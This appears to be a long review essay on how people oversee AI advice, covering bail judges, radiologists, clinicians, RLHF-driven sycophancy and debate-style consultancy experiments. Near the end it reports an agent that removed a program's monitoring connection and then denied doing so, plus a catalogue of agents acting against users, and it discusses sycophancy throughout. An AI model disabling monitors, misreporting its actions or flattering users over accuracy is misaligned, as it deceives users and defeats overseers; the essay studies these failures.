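Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. This meant estimating the misconduct rate if everyone below a given risk score were released, including people the judges had detained. Defendants came before judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix. For defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for different scores gave them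 the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The overall misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, about 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, but this figure is much less certain (its standard error is 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90% estimate).

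The judges' release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's recommendation changed from release to detain, so they didn't ignore it. But nobody recorded what the judges thought before they saw the recommendation, so the study can't show how much weight they gave it.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were imprecise, so Angelova and colleagues compared two broader groups to find what set the better judges apart. Judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm had an average misconduct rate 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's. The average for all other judges was 1.5 points below the algorithm's.

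The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and years of experience made no detectable difference. Both groups treated the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way but used other information differently. The less accurate judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors in their file, although those factors did predict misconduct. In a survey, they also gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

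Irrelevant events also influenced the less accurate judges. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The more accurate judges' release rate barely changed. Some bad overrides may therefore come from inconsistency rather than a settled belief that the algorithm is wrong.

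### Hiring managers and child-protection staff

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) found a similar pattern at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they know something the test can't measure. As with the judges, some of the overrides may still have been good.

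A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found useful overrides among staff at a child-abuse hotline, who used a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the tool to display wrong scores for some cases. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

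This shows that professionals can notice a malfunction without knowing about it in advance. They had other information about each case, so a badly wrong score could look out of place. But the study compared faulty scores with correct ones, so it doesn't show that the workers' overrides would have improved on a properly working tool. An AI's mistake may also be harder to notice when it follows from a plausible reading of the same evidence.

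### Radiologists who see an AI's prediction

Court and company records rarely show what a professional believed before seeing the algorithm's output. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They estimated the probability of each possible abnormality and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

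Most of the radiologists saw different patients in each condition. A second group assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. A third group assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

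The AI, a 2019 system called CheXpert that used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

The benefits and harms cancelled out on average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI confidently predicted that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the AI's prediction also made radiologists more accurate if they had been unsure, but less accurate if they had been confident that an abnormality was absent.

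Giving the AI too little weight can't explain these harms by itself. A person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up better informed than before. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for a second mistake, using a model based on odds, meaning the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

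The strength of the AI's evidence is the probability of its prediction if the abnormality is present, divided by the probability of that prediction if it is absent. A radiologist following Bayes' rule would take account of what they already know when judging this strength, and would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d). In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

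Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's prediction is independent evidence that multiplies those odds by nine. Bayes' rule raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reaches only 34%. Kovach and colleagues fitted a similar model to their data on guessing ages from faces and also found that people gave the AI too little weight.

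The second mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own, although both came from the same X-ray. In an invented example, 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. On its own, the AI's figure is evidence for the abnormality, because 30% is higher than 10%. But the AI analysed the same shadow, so its lower figure may be a reason for the radiologist to be less sure. A radiologist who treats the figure as independent evidence, and gives it the estimated weight, moves from 60% to 67%.

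When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their probabilities on average, whereas correctly combining the prediction with their own judgment would have lowered them. An overseer can therefore give an AI too little weight and still become more confident in a mistake after seeing its answer.

The researchers hadn't registered this modelling in advance, and they chose among only three main versions. The radiologists also differed a great deal, and only 48% of them improved on average when they saw the AI's predictions. Their experience and unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict who improved. But Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin that found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically. This fits the idea that overconfidence makes people use advice badly.

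In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. When the AI was better, the combination tended to be less accurate than the AI alone. When the person was better, it tended to be more accurate than the person alone. The experiments used systems that are now old, so the average is mainly of historical interest.

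### Professionals who follow wrong advice

Professionals can also rely on an AI too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

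Experience helped somewhat, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The drop probably overstates over-reliance, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, which may have helped, rather than with no suggestion at all. The radiologists also didn't give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, so we can't tell from the figures how often they gave up a correct one.

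Roy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate under either label, so the effect may not depend on the AI label.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hiding an AI's wrong predictions reduces the harm they do. In the study, 259 clinicians treated fictional patients based on real cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. They treated three patients without an AI, then six with one. For half of the clinicians, the AI showed every prediction. For the other half, it replaced its wrong predictions with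 a message that it deferred to the clinician.

The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones to make the system more realistic. The table shows results for decisions where they judged the AI's prediction potentially harmful.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
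|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred to them | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about their original level, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that the message didn't indicate a view either way. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference reliably.

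These findings are compatible with the evidence that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight. Dratsch and colleagues' most striking results, and all those in the table above, come from cases where the advice was wrong or potentially harmful. Such cases can't show how much correct advice the same people would reject.

### Knowledge, aims and fear of blame

Professionals may have good reasons for overriding an AI that is more accurate than they are. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists' assessments contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked. On an accuracy scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1, the AI scored 0.85, while an ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' assessments would have scored 0.88. Radiologists could easily lose this small potential gain by combining the two badly.

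Seeing an AI's prediction may also make people worse at using their own information. In the experiment in *Does AI Crowd Out Context*, clinical history improved radiologists' assessments most in the cases where it was most valuable, as long as they didn't see an AI's prediction. When they saw both, their assessments became worse in those cases. It would be sensible for radiologists to use clinical history less if the AI had already supplied some of the same information, but that can't justify less accurate assessments.

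A professional may also agree with an AI about the facts and still make a different decision. If missing a disease is nine times as harmful as treating a healthy patient, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. An AI that reports disease only above 50% will classify a patient as healthy when it estimates a 20% probability, and the doctor should override it even if they accept that estimate. Overriding yes-or-no advice therefore doesn't prove that a professional has discounted the AI's evidence. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for probabilities as well as decisions.

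In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, which removed differences in how lenient the judges wanted to be. To allow for judges caring more about some kinds of misconduct than others, they also weighted each offence by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Concern for racial fairness didn't seem to explain the result either, because the more accurate judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities among defendants with the same risk of misconduct.

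Professionals can have good reason to reject one kind of AI advice more often than another. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to study the introduction of an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 16% of its positive findings but only 3% of its negative ones. Only about one scan in ten showed a clot, so positive findings were more likely to be wrong. The paper reports that similar systems detect, on average, 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. At those rates, about 59% of positive findings would be false alarms, but fewer than 2% of negative findings would miss a clot. This hospital's AI must have raised fewer false alarms, because it flagged only 11% of scans.

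The radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year, but only about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no independent record of the correct diagnosis for each scan. They did have follow-up scans for some patients. When a radiologist had first diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. But treatment could have dissolved a real clot in the meantime, so this doesn't show that the first diagnosis was wrong.

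Fear of legal liability is another possible motive. A radiologist who worries about being sued for a missed disease might raise their estimate when the AI's is higher but refuse to lower it when the AI's is lower. Agarwal and colleagues tested and rejected this explanation, because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. But the experiment used the cases of past patients, whom no decision could harm. It shows that radiologists underweight an AI even without the risk of a lawsuit, but not how much liability affects them at work.

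Liability can also encourage people to follow an algorithm. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that it may have contributed to the fall in rejected findings, since a radiologist who dismisses a warning could be blamed for missing a clot. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, who might, for example, expect less blame for a release the algorithm supported.

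In nearly half of the overrides that Angelova and colleagues studied, the judge released someone the algorithm had recommended detaining. A judge who wanted to avoid blame would have had more reason to follow that recommendation, so fear of blame would be a poor explanation for these overrides.

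## What does the bias do to the oversight of more capable systems?

When an AI is only slightly more accurate than its overseer, the overseer loses little by keeping their own answers. The loss grows as the AI improves, because more of its disagreements with the overseer are then corrections. Suppose an overseer is right 70% of the time, the AI's mistakes are independent of theirs, and they switch to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment behaved roughly like this. If a is the overseer's accuracy, b is the AI's and s is the share of disagreements in which the overseer switches, the overseer's final accuracy is

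a + s(b − a)

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Overseer's final accuracy | Loss compared with always accepting the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 73% | 7 points |
| 90% | 79% | 76% | 14 points |
| 95% | 89% | 77.5% | 17.5 points |
| 100% | 100% | 79% | 21 points |

When the AI becomes more accurate, the overseer does too, but by only 30% as much. If the AI's accuracy rises by 20 points, from 80% to 100%, the overseer's rises by 6 points.

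### When an overseer's verdicts train the AI

Many developers also use human judgments to train their language models. Typically, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to mark down responses that contradict them, the language model will learn to avoid such responses.

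In an extreme case, an overseer who is right 70% of the time rewards an answer only if it matches their own. An AI that is always right would then be rewarded on 70% of questions, while an AI that always gave the overseer's answer would be rewarded on all of them. Real training is less crude, because raters often see reasons as well as answers, and developers also use other reward signals. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much training rewards agreement in practice.

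Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training just described.) In the standard version, the gap between two responses' reward scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters prefer agreement with a user's false belief to a correction 60% of the time, the gap is log(0.60 ÷ 0.40), or about 0.41. In the simplest case, where all agreeing responses get one score and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by

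e^(β × score gap)

where β measures how hard the training pushes the model towards high scores. A model that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time before training would do so 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. If raters instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, training at β = 5 would reduce agreement from 20% to about 3%. Training also has little to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs to begin with.

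Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers also sampled several new responses per question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and decreased on the rest.

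Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer responses that agree with the user. Raters may like a supportive tone even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and prefer the response that matches it. Only the second reason involves discounting an AI that disagrees with the rater. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if this reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the people who write the prompts also rate the responses, but they haven't tested this.

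### Do people reward agreement in practice?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act impulsively. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely made the problem worse (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

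OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had relied on users' approval both in training the update and in the test meant to catch its faults.

Experiments also find that people tend to like an AI that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 9% higher on average. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the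 others to say their chosen AI understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

People may dislike opposition more than they like agreement. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less when it opposed their view (an average rating of 4.56) than when it reinforced that view (5.17) or gave a balanced account (5.49).

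Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared people's ratings with a measure of accuracy. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. The baseline had no special instructions, the "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic versions were told to be agreeable to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

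About 400 people then each used one of the versions, half to discuss policies such as a four-day working week and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. But the two sycophantic versions didn't score significantly better than the baseline, so extra flattery doesn't seem to have improved the ratings. The low ratings also don't show that people penalised the objective version for being right, because the accuracy scores came from different questions and the policy debates had no correct answers.

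Developers' training data give weaker evidence of a preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analysed three collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' responses, and HH-RLHF, where paid workers act as users, the preferred responses were only slightly more likely to agree with the user when they shouldn't have. In the third, Community Alignment, there was almost no difference. Raters more often favoured agreement when the user's claim was valid.

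These results count against the idea that models flatter people simply because raters generally prefer flattery. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that raters who reward agreement with valid claims could still teach a model to favor agreement in general. Training could also amplify a slight bias. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, if raters preferred agreement with false beliefs only 52% of the time, training at β = 10 would raise the model's rate of agreement from 20% to 36%.

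Sycophancy can also come from other models. Developers sometimes use a "teacher" model to generate preference data, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) concludes that the choice of teacher can make the trained model more sycophantic. The researchers took 1,000 exam questions that every model had answered correctly, told each model it was wrong, and counted how often it gave in. Overseers' preferences are therefore a plausible cause of sycophancy, but not the only one, and how much they contribute is unknown.

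### Overseers who mostly deferred

The danger discussed so far is that overseers reject an AI's corrections, but Recchia and colleagues found overseers who mostly did the opposite. They studied consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and a person judges it. Many consultancy experiments make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy, where the AI gives the answer it favours, and told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

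In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They estimated the probability of each option, questioned GPT-3.5 in a live chat, and then gave a final estimate. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

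Participants' first answers were right 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. After chatting with the AI, they were right 71% of the time, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the AI's direct answers. The average probability they gave to those answers rose from 0.53 to 0.81. Participants were somewhat critical, because the chat multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. But they usually became more confident in wrong answers too.

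The published figures also show some under-reliance. Participants gave 768 final answers. The AI's direct answer was wrong in 192 of these cases, and participants got 72 of them right. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they did not accept the AI's answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right. So although participants mostly deferred to the AI, they still lost more by resisting correct answers than they gained by catching mistakes.

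The AI's own replies also helped participants in some of the 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the AI supported the correct answer during the chat, despite having given the wrong one when the researchers asked. The reverse may also have happened, which could explain some of the 100 or so correct answers that participants didn't accept. In 40 other conversations, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. An AI that was consistently wrong, or good at deceiving people, would be harder to catch this way.

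Half of the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong and did not detectably reduce their accuracy when it was right.

It isn't clear that the arguments helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. People who read them moved about two thirds as far towards the AI's answer as the other group did (1.07 against 1.60 in log-odds), and a test found no significant improvement in how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They may have caught more mistakes partly because they trusted the AI less in general. Their probability estimates were also less accurate than the other group's, because trusting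 an AI that is right three times in four usually makes an estimate more accurate.

### More research, but no more accuracy

The second study gave people more time and let them use the internet. The 106 participants, all freelance workers, answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probabilities, read GPT-4's answer and supporting argument, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

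Half of the participants also got a list of AI-written research questions. In one task, participants chose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the AI suggested looking up the two verbs that differed between the options. The guidance didn't help, as participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert, so better guidance might have worked.

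On average, participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of the 39 people in a second wave, who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias in favour of the AI. They suggest that people became more confident in its conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

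Another explanation is that the AI made mistakes on questions where the available web pages were misleading, so people would have reached the same wrong answers without it. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare how confident people became in those answers when they researched the questions with and without seeing the AI's answers.

Ten other people did the research without AI and were right 73% of the time, about as often as people who had seen the AI's answers. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have helped weaker participants and held back stronger ones. But the group was very small, and Recchia and colleagues recruited it separately from the main study.

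### Why an earlier study was more encouraging

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an AI did better on exam questions and on questions about a long text than either people or the AI did alone. The result seemed to show that people could oversee an AI that knew more than they did just by talking to it.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest that, on the exam questions, people gained by using knowledge the AI lacked. A person could do well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't, without judging whether its reasoning was sound. As this would predict, participants sent fewer messages before a correct answer than before a wrong one, averaging 4.5 and 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

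This evidence is indirect, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The reanalysis also found no such pattern for questions about a long text, so people may have gained in some other way on those.

If the explanation is right, the benefit will shrink as AIs improve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the AI is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and defers to the AI on the rest, they get 20% + (0.70 × 80%) = 76% right, which is 6 percentage points better than the AI alone. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same strategy gets 98.4% right, a gain of less than half a percentage point.

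### Do people defer only where they have no view?

Recchia and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the idea that overseers simply reject whatever contradicts them. The results could be consistent with the evidence for egocentric discounting if people discount an AI's advice when they already hold a view and defer when they don't. Most of the participants knew little about surgery or Lojban, so they had few opinions of their own to defend.

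*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tests this fairly directly, using 206 cases in which 27 people solving visual puzzles gave a different answer from the AI. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they rated their confidence at 1 out of 5, and 35.9% of the time when they rated it at 5. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the sample was small.

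In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments, too, confident teams failed to take correct advice far more often than unsure teams did. The strongest teams tended to rely on the AIs too little and the weakest too much, although there were only nine teams.

But people don't always stick to what they know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants in five experiments could decline to answer, but hardly ever did once they had access to AI advice, which was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, those with the advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right. They may have seen the AI's answer before settling on their own, though, so this doesn't show that they abandoned a firm view.

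Kovach and colleagues' experiment on guessing ages from faces is harder to reconcile with the idea, because people changed their guesses most when the AI contradicted a strong belief. Even in the puzzle study, people gave up more than a third of the answers they felt most sure of.

The evidence suggests that confident people tend to switch to an AI's answer less often. But none of these studies varied people's confidence at random, so confident people may keep their answers because they are more often right. If the tendency holds in oversight, experts would be most likely to reject an AI's corrections in their own field and to miss its mistakes in other fields.

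### Why more trust isn't the remedy

Telling an overseer who rejects too many corrections to trust the AI more could raise the overseer's accuracy, but the overseer would also give up more right answers. In the opening example, if the AI is 95% accurate and the overseer switches in 90% of disagreements instead of 30%, the overseer's accuracy rises from 77.5% to 92.5%. Over 1,000 questions, the overseer would initially be right and the AI wrong on about 35. The overseer would give up the right answer on about 32 of these instead of about 10.

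More trust makes people accept more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong. Better discrimination means accepting more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, or rejecting more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance that requires the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and a willingness to act on it.

As AIs improve, overseers must get better at telling their wrong answers from their right ones. When a 70% accurate overseer disagrees with an 80% accurate AI, they must be at least 1.7 times as likely to reject its answer when it is wrong as when it is right to do better than someone who always accepts it. This rises to about 8 times for a 95% accurate AI and 42 times for a 99% accurate one. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so participants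 needed to reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate of its right ones, but they did so at about twice the rate.

Most people would therefore be right more often if they accepted everything a very capable AI told them. But an overseer who did this would add nothing to the AI's training, because every answer would earn the same reward, and would never find out if the AI became less accurate. If the AI told the truth on nearly every question but lied about its own conduct, the overseer could be right almost every time and still miss every lie.

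AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have already given false accounts of what they did. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports an incident that OpenAI discovered on October 6, 2026. While moving a program to a new version, an agent removed the program's connection to a monitoring system so that the result would match a reference version. It then told the user it hadn't removed the monitor. OpenAI said the behaviour might be an example of "benign" over-persistence, but that it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

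Whatever the cause, a user who trusted the agent more would have been more likely to believe it. People also seem most inclined to defer when they have no view of their own, and the user may have had none about whether the monitor was still there. A general suspicion of AI would not have been much better, since it would also have led the user to doubt true reports. The user needed to check the program to tell true reports from false ones.

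*Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, which suggests that a quick check may not always be enough. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so an agent that successfully hid what it did wouldn't be in it.

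## Does it help to change when and how the advice is shown?

Asking overseers to trust an AI more mostly replaces under-reliance with over-reliance, and asking them to trust it less mostly does the reverse. Researchers have therefore tried changing when and how overseers receive advice, while leaving the final decision with them. An overseer might have to answer before seeing the AI's verdict, read an explanation with it, or get a second opinion. Ideally, such a change would reduce one error without increasing the other.

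Some of these experiments need broader definitions of under-reliance and over-reliance. When people see the AI's answer before forming their own, researchers usually count every rejection of correct advice as under-reliance and every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have given the same answer alone.

### Answering first or seeing the AI first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, varied when 19 veterinary radiologists saw an AI's assessment of X-rays. The radiologists checked 40 images of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with each image. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the assessment and could revise them. The AI gave its confidence that each finding was present and flagged those at 60% or above.

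The radiologists who saw the AI's advice first marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Fogliato and colleagues also compared accuracy on the findings where they expected experts to agree most about the diagnosis. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its advice first were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its advice first were right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who answered first.

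Answering first therefore seems to have reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, although 19 people are too few to establish such small differences. If these differences are real, answering first prevented four mistakes for every 100 wrong AI assessments and caused two for every 100 right ones. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than two thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings.

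The radiologists who answered first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses that the AI contradicted. Only about half of the AI's flags were correct, so they often had good reason to keep their answer, and the low revision rate is not clear evidence of severe discounting. The form also marked every finding as absent by default, so some of the answers they kept may have been ones they had never considered.

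*The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (Joaquin, 2023), a master's thesis, found a larger effect of order in a financial task. In the study, 183 online workers estimated start-ups' chances of success from four ratings of each company. People often change such estimates too little in response to new information. Without advice, participants rated weak companies' chances too high and strong companies' too low, with an average error of 20.7 percentage points. Those who answered first and then saw an AI's estimate had an average error of 18.6 points, not significantly better than those without advice. Those who saw the AI's estimate from the start averaged 12.7 points.

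In one experiment, seeing the advice first made people use it more. The AI was always right, although participants believed it was 80% accurate, so using its advice more could only help and the experiment couldn't measure over-reliance.

Joaquin reviews older experiments with human advice, which found conflicting effects of order. In 2006, Koehler and Beauregard found that people ended up closer to an adviser's estimate if they saw it before making their own. In 2015, Rader and colleagues found the opposite when the advice was close to a typical guess. People who saw the advice first seemed to ask themselves whether the true answer was higher or lower, then moved away from the advice in that direction.

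A trial with a language model found little overall difference between giving doctors the AI's advice from the start and giving it after they had worked alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who first worked alone scored 75% before seeing its assessment and 82% afterwards. The gap between 85% and 82% wasn't statistically significant, although doctors who used the AI first scored about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

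But the two groups didn't get the same advice. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI tended to repeat them, despite instructions to assess the case independently. In a sample of cases, the AI's assessment included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. A system that collects overseers' answers first should hide them from the AI, because an AI that repeats a mistake can't correct it.

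In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors rarely abandoned a correct first answer after seeing an AI's suggestions. With these suggestions, they put the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Most of the gap between the assisted doctors and GPT-5 therefore probably came from correct suggestions that the doctors didn't adopt.

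Having overseers answer before they see the AI's advice protects their independent judgment, because they have to examine the evidence themselves. But it also gives them an answer to defend. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the more confident people were in their first answers, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's, even after the researchers controlled for which answers were right. The researchers didn't test whether committing to an answer makes people more confident in it. If it does, answering first will do more harm as AIs improve, because there will be fewer AI mistakes for overseers to catch and more of the advice they resist will be right.

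Overseers could also read the original evidence before seeing the AI's account of it. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products after reading the seller's description. They rated them again after reading an AI summary of customers' reviews and after reading the reviews themselves, in one order or the other. The summary changed ratings more when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. But the products had no correct rating, so reducing the AI's influence wasn't necessarily an improvement. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so overseers may also misjudge how much an AI affects them.

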